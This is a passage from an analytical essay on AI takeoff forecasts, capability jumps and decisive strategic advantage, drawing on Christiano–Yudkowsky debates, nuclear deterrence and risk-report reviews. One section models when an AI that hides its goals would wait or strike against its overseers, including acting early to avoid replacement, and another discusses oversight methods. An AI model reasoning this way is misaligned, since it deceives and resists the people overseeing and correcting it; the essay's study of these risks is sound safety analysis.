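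### Chess and Go

Games are a useful place to look for jumps because players have ratings. In the Elo system, a player who is rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. Suppose a program improves by a steady 200 points a year, and ignore draws. Its chance of winning a five-game match against a champion changes like this:

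| Year | Rating compared with champion | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | under 1% |
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | +400 | 91% | over 99% |

Someone who followed only the matches would see the program go from hopeless to unbeatable in four years, although it never improved faster than usual. At 50 points a year, the same change would take 16 years.

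Chess programs improved fairly slowly, taking decades to get from strong amateur to world champion. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 before winning one in 1997. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

Computer Go improved faster. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance against Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed. In 2021 he used AlphaGo as evidence that AI can break sharply from its past trend.

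Christiano thought this exaggerated the jump. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of playing strength, which DeepMind equated with 230 Elo points. By DeepMind's figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012. That was roughly in line with the trend, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

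Christiano found a real jump in the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier pace of roughly 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, so it came eleven years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and noted that games between versions of a program tend to exaggerate the gap between them. But he thought he had also understated the jump in other ways, and his final estimate was about ten years, which makes AlphaGo Zero a borderline discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

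Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before anyone had heard of AlphaGo. That answers the charge that the trend was picked in hindsight, but it leaves open whether a one-stone difference in strength means the same thing among professionals as among amateurs.

Christiano attributed the jump to increased spending. Individual programmers and small groups had written the earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took up the problem with far more engineers and computing power. Yudkowsky answered, as he had about the Wright Flyer, that plenty of companies had been spending billions on better software, but a team of about fifteen people using Google's chips had no serious competition in building a system like AlphaGo.

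These accounts of AlphaGo are compatible. More investment can explain why the ratings rose so quickly, but the rise was still sudden for AlphaGo's opponents. AlphaGo is weaker evidence about the most heavily funded parts of AI today, because no company could now multiply spending on them as easily as DeepMind did with Go.

### Coding tools since 2021

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He expected annual revenue from coding tools to quickly reach some level below $10 million and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He might have been willing to bet on "literally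 anything else" against Christiano's forecast.

He would have won that bet. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began charging for Copilot, a coding assistant first built on Codex, in June 2022. Two years later, Microsoft said Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been in 2018, when GitHub's revenue was reportedly at least $200 million a year. In November 2025, the maker of Cursor, a code editor built around AI, announced its revenue had passed $1 billion a year. Anthropic reported that its coding tool, Claude Code, reached the same level that month, half a year after its full release. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's revenue was more than $2.5 billion a year.

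If Christiano's path starts at $10 million in 2022, it reaches $80 million in 2025. By the end of that year, Cursor and Claude Code alone had annualised revenue of about $2 billion, roughly 25 times as much. Growing that much from $10 million required revenue to double every five or six months. Annualised figures multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, and they don't measure profit, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them close to Christiano's numbers. The first piece of evidence in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* is that AI revenue "explodes".

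Christiano was more accurate about the order of events. He expected early versions to be worth a modest amount and later ones more as people improved them. Copilot at first mostly suggested the next few lines of code, and people paid for it even though it was often wrong. Later tools could work through a whole task. Claude Code entered a market that weaker tools had already opened, though its growth from nothing to a billion dollars in six months looks like the kind of leap Yudkowsky had in mind. Several companies had competing products, and each could see roughly what the others were doing.

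Revenue is also a poor measure of jumps in ability, as both men pointed out. Programmers take time to adopt a tool, so income rises gradually after a sudden advance, and competition can keep prices low even when the tool becomes much more useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described two models from late 2025 as getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became practical. In the table of checking times, a tool crosses such a line when its success rate rises from 10 to 30 percent. It might do so for many programmers in the same month if their tasks are alike.

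### Other forecasts from the same conversations

The two men also disagreed about whether GPT-3 lacked something essential. Christiano didn't think it was missing a "core of generality", and expected it to improve gradually to human level. Yudkowsky expected a major change of design first. The leading models with published designs still descend from the transformer, the architecture of GPT-3. But since 2024 companies have used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on what would count as a major change. Christiano listed possible changes, and Yudkowsky classed several as major. Christiano pointed out that by this standard the field was already making more than one major change a year.

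AI spending has moved in the direction Christiano expected. Yudkowsky said that a single AI project costing more than $50 billion would look a little like Christiano's world, and that $10 trillion would look much more like it. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

Christiano wrongly argued that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, could not keep charging so much more than its chips cost to make, since Google seemed to be catching up. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 65 percent in the financial year ending in January 2022 to 75 percent three years later. Rivals invested heavily but did not quickly remove its lead.

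Christiano also listed things he didn't expect before the world economy had doubled within a four-year period. One was an automated researcher that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. World output is growing far more slowly than that, yet AI systems now do much of this kind of work. Whether his forecast was wrong depends on how many of those experiments a system must be able to finish alone to count as such a researcher.

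### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one test of their disagreement, which was whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In this yearly contest, school students work on six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI gold below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two, while a failure would favour Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1.

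In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on a problem. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that scored 35 within the students' time limits. That was the score needed for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Christiano had given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem under contest conditions, and this did not happen.

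Christiano had said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30 to 50 percent. The result is good evidence that he underestimated the speed of progress, but weaker evidence for a sudden jump, because a system had almost reached gold a year earlier. The medal made the difference look larger than it was, since a score of 28 points meant four solved problems and 35 meant five.

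Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster in each new field, as it had in Go compared with chess, and this has held up in mathematics. Christiano replied that AI would take years, not decades, to get from the level of an average high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. Both were right about the Olympiad. AI then advanced even faster, helping to settle the best-known open problem in mathematics sixteen months after the gold medals.

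### How uneven AI is in late 2026

AI systems that can do such mathematics still fail at many ordinary jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

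If a three-hour task takes half an hour to check, the rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 percent increases the time saved from 6 to 29 percent. The agents became much more useful within seven months, without any obvious jump in their abilities. However, the estimate is less reliable because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would go up even if the agents stayed the same. If they started handing over harder tasks, the success rate would understate the improvement.

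The work also costs money. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days, though supplying it costs OpenAI less. Some researchers used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether AI agents can do it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that AI can often complete very large software engineering projects if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. An agent with a good set of tests can try something, see it fail and try again thousands of times. A smaller task may be harder if the only way to judge the code is to run it for a month with real customers.

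The same essay estimates that during 2025 the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled about every three and a half months. That is nearly an elevenfold increase in a year. If it continued, an AI limited to three-hour tasks would reach 32-hour tasks about a year later. But it would still fail about half of those tasks, and the measure mostly covers work that a computer can score.

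Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anyone trying to recognise a nearly complete capability faces this problem. Once a model solves almost every task in a test, its score can hardly rise, even if the model is still getting much better. Testers then need longer and harder tasks, and may have to pay skilled people for days of work to time each one.

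### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, and said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a version posted five days after the original is only 76,000 lines long.

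The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. There are infinitely many of these zeros, and their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. In 1989 Brian Conrey proved that at least two-fifths of them lie on the line. By 2020, mathematicians had used computers to check more than 12 trillion without finding an exception. Neither result was close to a proof, since a single important zero off the line would make the hypothesis false.

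Partial results were still useful. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes, using a computer check of a finite part of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had also proved many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. All of these became unconditional in November 2026, so the last step did have a large and immediate effect within mathematics.

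The proof also came before the rapid economic growth that Christiano forecast in 2021. If a proof that a mathematician helped to steer counts as automated, this is slight evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, by the odds the two men gave at the time.

The proof is a better test of what Ngo and Yudkowsky said about shallow thinking. Ngo predicted that machines would be able to do mathematics with shallow methods, as they can with Go. Yudkowsky had the same feeling, though he thought mathematics might be less shallow than Go. He said he would be astonished if keeping up with the far reaches of human mathematics proved harder than developing nanotechnology. AI has reached the far edge of mathematics and nobody has a molecular factory, so the order so far is as they expected.

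It is harder to say whether the thinking was shallow. The shorter version shows that the seventeen million lines were not essential, so the length doesn't establish that the work took an enormous number of small steps. Claude is also a general-purpose model that writes software and discusses people's problems with them, so it isn't an example of a mathematician too shallow to notice humans. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if people got good science out of shallow systems within five years, he would ask whether the systems had learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep. That may be right, but it makes the distinction between shallow and deep hard to test, because any success can then count as either.

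The proof removes one reason to doubt that AI could help develop nanotechnology. Solving a problem that had been open since 1859 presumably required some new ideas, so AI now seems to have at least some of the ability to invent concepts, which AlphaFold lacked. An AI that can keep millions of steps consistent could also help with the calculations needed to design a molecular machine.

The proof checker Lean can show almost immediately whether a step is valid, but no instrument can check a step involving reactive molecules that quickly. Suppose a problem takes a million attempts. If each takes a second to check, the AI finishes in about 12 days. If each takes a week in a laboratory, the work takes about 19 years, even with a thousand laboratories running in parallel. An AI needs less from the physical world in mathematics than in any other field, so success there is little evidence of how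 much experimental work a molecular factory would need.

### Organisations and the pace of change

Even when an AI works, other people may take a long time to make use of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than technical progress will. They expect AI to be transformative, but they reject the view that superintelligence would remove every obstacle between a new ability and its effects.

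Electric power is a familiar example of such a delay. American factories could buy working electric motors from the 1880s, but many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

Coding tools spread much faster than that, which suggests the delay varies widely. A programmer can try a new tool in an afternoon, test what it produces and go back to the old way if it fails. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis needs evidence from patients, trained staff and somebody to take responsibility for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for hospitals than for software companies.

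Yudkowsky largely agrees with them about these obstacles, but thinks the obstacles apply only until an AI can bypass them. The growth in coding tools' revenue can't show whether an AI will do that, because all the revenue came from customers who chose to pay.

An AI company that uses its own models for research is an intermediate case. It doesn't have to persuade hospitals or regulators, and its staff know the technology better than anyone. OpenAI's researchers have every reason to hand over their work to agents, yet in October the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received. The main limit there seems to be what the agents can do, at least for now.

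## From a powerful technology to a decisive advantage

The value of a technical lead depends on what its owner can do with it before rivals copy it or find another way to respond. In December 1906 the British navy put HMS *Dreadnought* into service. The ship was faster than other battleships and had ten heavy guns, where most had four. Germany had a battleship of the same type in service less than three years later. The new design also made older battleships nearly useless, including the dozens Britain already had, so Britain had to outbuild Germany to stay ahead.

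### How long a lead lasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one group could dominate the world even if AI progressed gradually. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

He suggested that for much of history a 30-year lead wasn't enough to conquer everyone else, but that since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been. An army of 1230 had much the same equipment as one of 1200, whereas the United States in 1945 had radar and atomic bombs, which no country had in 1915. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a group in a soft takeoff would need a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years, which is already fairly common.

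Nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo attributes this to spies, who had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. Samuel Slater, for example, memorized the design of England's cotton-spinning machines, left the country in 1789, and had the machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In a soft takeoff, though, a single company could keep its ideas secret, and spies would have only a few years or months to steal them.

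Kokotajlo has also pointed to the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Steel and horses helped, but Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. This suggests that a moderate technical lead can give a decisive advantage when combined with allies or luck.

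In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find 10 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the same 30 secret ideas put it less than four months ahead. If dominance takes 300 secret ideas, which is 30 years of work at the old pace or three at the new one, the project still needs 270 more.

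Whether it can do so depends on how fast it finds ideas and how long it can keep them. If the world finds *R* new ideas a year, the project finds a share *s* of them, and each stays secret for *T* years on average, its stock of secrets levels off at

$$s \times R \times T$$

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Ideas found worldwide per year | Project's share | Average life of a secret | Stock of secrets |
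|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 2 years | 60 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 2 years | 600 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 years | 200 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.2 years | 60 |

Faster research helps the leader only if leaks don't speed up just as much. Kokotajlo thought leaks would speed up less than AI research, but he was unsure whether the difference would be large enough. He guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough of a lead. He now thinks gradual progress makes dominance less likely if the lead project does only a small part of the work.

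Christiano had raised a different objection to the 2019 version. He argued that a company that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than its competitors and can afford less computing power, so it should fall behind. A project able to outspend everyone else combined would already control a large part of the world economy, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo answered that companies can survive for years on investors' money. He later accepted that this gets harder when the economy is growing very fast, because investors in a project with no sales soon become poor compared with everyone else.

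A company can avoid some of this conflict by selling access to a technology without handing it over. Google has long done this with its search engine, and AI companies do it with models that customers can use but not copy. Rivals can still learn from a model's answers, so selling access probably shortens a lead somewhat.

Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. But Kokotajlo imagined a company taking control of the American government by lobbying and other political means, rather than fighting the United States. AI systems would probably have taken control of the company first. Small groups have often gained control of large ones, so comparing a company's resources with a country's may do little to settle whether such a takeover could succeed.

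### Warheads that survive

Rivals who can't copy a technology may still be able to make it too dangerous to use. For example, a state might have 1,500 nuclear warheads, close to the 1,550 that the 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy. An enemy might then develop a way to disable them before the state can launch them.

| Chance of disabling each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
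|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | practically zero |
| 99% | 15 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 99.9% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99.99% | 0.15 | 86% |

An attacker that could stop 90 percent of an enemy's 1,500 warheads would still face 150, enough to destroy most of a large country's cities. At 99 percent it would still face 15, so an attacker that wants to escape unharmed gains almost nothing from the first 99 percent of the capability.

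The last column assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, but real warheads are kept in groups, so the average number left is by itself a poor guide to the attacker's risk. If the state keeps its 1,500 warheads on 15 submarines, and the enemy has a 99 percent chance of finding each submarine, the average number left is still 15. But the enemy now has an 86 percent chance of destroying everything and a 14 percent chance of facing at least 100 warheads.

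Several partial capabilities can also be effective together. If an enemy disables 90 percent of 1,500 warheads on the ground and shoots down 90 percent of the rest in flight, 15 get through. A third measure that stopped 90 percent of those would leave 1.5. But nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target. An enemy that expects to stop 99 percent of the warheads, but sees a one-in-ten chance of stopping only half, has to consider that 750 might get through.

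A capability that does not end deterrence can still change what each side can demand. A country that lost 15 cities would suffer terribly but might survive as a country, whereas it probably would not survive 1,500 explosions. The stronger state's threats over something it cares about greatly therefore become more believable, and the weaker state may give way on lesser matters. The weaker state could build more weapons, but it would need 15,000 to keep 150 after a 99 percent effective attack. A cheaper response is to launch at the first sign of an attack, which increases the danger from false alarms. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that if states lose the ability to strike back after an attack, there may be no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping.

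### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until 29 August 1949. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

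One reason is that the United States had a complete weapon but a small arsenal. It had nine bombs in 1946. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of the country's bombs was assembled. In 1948 the country had about 50 bombs and only some 30 bombers that could carry them. American planners also had poor maps of many Soviet targets.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they didn't expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe, so the Soviet Union could have responded without an atomic bomb of its own.

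Truman and much of the American public were also reluctant to fight another war, especially one that began with destroying 70 cities. A leader with fewer scruples might have gained more from the same weapons, though the Harmon committee's estimates suggest that even a ruthless one would have faced a long war.

In 1946 the United States tried to bargain, offering to give up its bombs after an international authority had taken control of atomic energy and begun inspections. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It was already working on its own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its first one closely copied the Nagasaki design. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place in 1949, so the United States overestimated its lead by about four years.

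The American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had finished building the forces that could have made it decisive. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear bombs. If the Soviet Union had still had none, American threats might have been much harder to resist.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2021 review suggested using economic power to set an upper limit on what dominance requires, reasoning that anyone controlling more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest. The American case is a reason for caution about even that limit. In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs, but its government did not think it could easily defeat the Soviet Union.

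### The dispute over superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to give a much greater advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to a lead of 20 or 30 years at the normal pace. He illustrates such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

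Before the ground war began, the coalition had spent months moving forces into place and more than five weeks bombing Iraqi forces. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years after the war, because the coalition had decided only to drive his army out of Kuwait. The war is good evidence that a side with a 20-year lead can win battles with very few losses, but weaker evidence about what it would take to control a large country with nuclear weapons.

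Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years would be decisive even against such a country. Better sensors could find submarines, large numbers of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if progress is fast. His argument depends on several technologies becoming highly reliable at once, and he doesn't estimate how many warheads would survive. The outcome would depend on the difference between stopping 99 percent of 1,500 warheads, which would let 15 through, and stopping 99.99 percent, which would probably let none through.

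He also doubts that the United States will keep its lead by default. He wrote in 2024 that China could easily steal the main algorithms, or a finished AI, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that being first matters much less if AI has no sudden threshold, because a country that falls behind can usually steal the technology and catch up, as with cars or stealth bombers.

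In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military power, since rivals could otherwise keep up with projects of their own, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument, without arguing that either will hold, and ask whether a race would then make sense.

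Katzke and Futerman conclude that a nearly complete capability wouldn't give a decisive advantage, largely because rivals would have reason to attack before the leader finished. A state that knows an enemy's project will leave it unable to defend itself has a reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hacking or with a limited strike. The leader avoids this only if its rivals don't understand what is coming, if it can hide the project, or if its rivals think they can win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think such a large project would be very hard to hide. On this reasoning, a nearly complete capability might leave its owner worse off than having none, because it could provoke an attack it couldn't defeat.

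Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state might start a preventive war merely because it believed its enemy was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, the other countries might catch up in time, and coming second would be much less frightening.

How much a state would gain by racing alone affects whether states should race at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a table of payoffs in which each of two states gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. Katzke and Futerman think that states would do better by jointly holding back than by racing alone, since even a lone racer risks war and loss of control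 over its AI. If holding back together is worth 4, racing alone is worth 3, and the other payoffs stay the same, a state should hold back as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. These numbers only express the assumptions, but they show why inspections matter so little in the first case and so much in the second, where a state's best choice depends on what the other does.

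### Using it, selling it, bargaining or waiting

The holder of a partial capability can sell it before it is complete, and the money may pay for the missing parts. But buyers want to know what they are getting, and a good demonstration also shows rivals what is possible. The Wright brothers refused to show their machine for this reason and lost years of their lead. Some capabilities are also easier to sell than others. A tool that helps programmers is valuable to thousands of customers who aren't seeking a decisive advantage, while only a few governments might buy a method that disables 90 percent of an enemy's warheads.

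Bargaining is difficult when one state can't trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer any split between 40 and 60. Now suppose one of them will soon complete a capability that raises its chance of winning to 95 percent. It could then expect 85 from a war, so it would offer its rival no more than 15. A rival that foresees this expects 40 from fighting now and at most 15 from waiting. The first state could promise an even split to avoid war, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

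Aschenbrenner's plan is a bargain of this kind. As Amadori and colleagues report, he wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win. They would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that America won't interfere in their affairs. He hopes this will prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But his plan requires rivals to take no action against America until its victory is clear, and then to trust a country that no longer needs their consent. Outside inspection, or an arrangement that left rivals some means of retaliating, would make the promise easier to believe.

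An AI that would lose everything by failing has little reason to act on a good chance of success if it expects a near-certain one later. Yudkowsky's remark about AI systems that hide their actions concerns this choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose the AI's present position is worth 90 to it, success is worth 100 and failure is worth nothing. It should act only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, people will see nothing unusual for seven and a half years, and then the AI's behaviour will change suddenly even though its ability has risen steadily throughout.

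The same reasoning gives a different answer for a holder with little to lose. If its present position is worth only 10, it should act once its chance of success passes 10 percent. This might be the situation of an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months with a newer model that has different goals, or of a government that expects to lose a war or an election.

Rivals also make waiting risky. If we ignore the value of the present position, a holder who can act either now or a year from now does better by waiting only if the risk of losing the opportunity in the meantime is small enough.

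| Chance of success now | Chance a year from now | Waiting pays if the risk of losing the opportunity is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

A holder whose chance of success is poor but improving quickly has good reason to wait. As the capability nears completion, each further year of waiting improves that chance by less, so even a small risk from a rival is enough to favour acting. This is a reason not to expect every holder to wait until success is nearly certain. A holder that cares much less about next year than about this one will act even sooner.

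Developers run many copies of an AI model at once, which gives people another chance of a warning. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1-in-500 chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one does is 86 percent. But copies of the same model may reason alike, in which case they would mostly act early together or wait together. A model that expects its successors to share its goals also has less reason to fear replacement, and so less reason to act early. The absence of early attempts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people can rule out that the models are deliberately waiting.

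### Weak systems and pivotal acts

Many people hope to use AI that is too weak to be dangerous to make stronger AI safe. In the terms of the 2021 conversations, they want a system whose nearly complete capability is enough for a pivotal act but not for a takeover. Yudkowsky thinks practically no such system exists. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last of those conversations, he compares the request for safely weak systems that can save the world to "asking for nonwet water".

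He suspects that the idea seems plausible because people keep it vague. They picture the helpful AI supplying instructions for building nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. The instructions might run to megabytes that no human could check, and the hint wouldn't save anyone. He called an AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock" if its plans are so weak that carrying them out can have no very large effects.

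He also proposed a test for modest kinds of help from AI. If reviewing the research literature were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million for humans to do it. Rohin Shah replied that spending $50 million on good assistants didn't seem crazy, but agreed that this wasn't the main issue. The test can expose weak proposals, but it assumes that people already fund whatever is valuable. It also misses work that is too expensive to give to humans but becomes worthwhile when AI makes it thousands of times cheaper.

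Shah gave three examples of more substantial help. An AI could examine another AI's internals and label each part in terms people can understand. It could rewrite the other AI as a readable program. Or it could search for situations where the other AI would behave badly, so that developers could train it to behave better or check whether earlier training had worked. Shah thought that a system could know a lot about how AI represents human concepts without being a general planner.

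Yudkowsky had thought of similar methods and wanted people to try them. He estimated that about 5 percent of such ideas work, so testing 60 might yield three. But he expected the results to provide mainly better evidence that an AI was planning to kill everyone, and no way to change its plans. Shah pointed out that searching for bad behaviour does provide a way to change the system. Yudkowsky doubted that this kind of training would fix the underlying problem. Shah concluded that their main disagreement was over how hard it is to make such systems safe, rather than whether weak AI could help.

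Shah argues more broadly that a safety method can be valuable without working at every level of intelligence. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at level 50 and can perform a pivotal act only at level 60. Yudkowsky thinks, roughly, that no safe system reaches 60. But if developers can combine several imperfect methods to raise the danger point to 65, the system is both useful and reasonably safe between 60 and 65. One such method is to let an AI propose plans but not carry them out, so that a harmful plan has to be complicated enough to fool the people reading it. Yudkowsky thinks this adds little, because any plan powerful enough to save the world would be too complicated for its readers to check.

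Richard Ngo wanted to drop the word "narrow" because the systems he had in mind included general ones that aren't intelligent and independent enough to destroy the world. He noted that humans are generally intelligent. People have made great scientific advances though no one person could take over the world, so general ability alone does not make a system unstoppable. Yudkowsky could answer that human scientists have not yet solved the alignment problem, and that an AI able to solve it for them would be a much better planner than they are.

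How much partial gains add up to depends on whether the methods miss the same problems. If ten methods each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, together they remove about 65 percent of the original risk. But if all ten miss the same kind of deception, they don't reduce the risk from it. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a change that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent isn't pivotal, but forty changes of that size would raise it to 90 percent. The gains would also have to last. Yudkowsky expects AI to keep getting easier to build, so somebody who hasn't adopted the forty improvements could still cause a disaster.

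Yudkowsky and Shah also disagreed about whether lessons from weak systems would carry over to strong ones. Developers can train an AI on tasks where it can do no serious harm and people can judge its answers. But a system capable of a pivotal act would face choices unlike any in its training. Yudkowsky expected its planning skill to carry over to those choices, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no particular reason to expect either safety or disaster, and compared Yudkowsky's worry to assuming that a robot trained only on blue cars couldn't drive a red one.

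In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment was low. It acknowledged that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make it larger. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

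Their review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so their judgement is a best guess.

This supports Yudkowsky on one point, that safety that comes from weakness goes away as models improve unless something else replaces it in time. But it counts against the idea that safe systems are no more useful than rocks. By late May, Anthropic's models had already found flaws that maintainers of widely used software confirmed and fixed. Such work is valuable without being pivotal, and Shah hopes that enough of it, aimed at AI safety, will make a lasting difference.

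The margin may already be narrow in AI research itself. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
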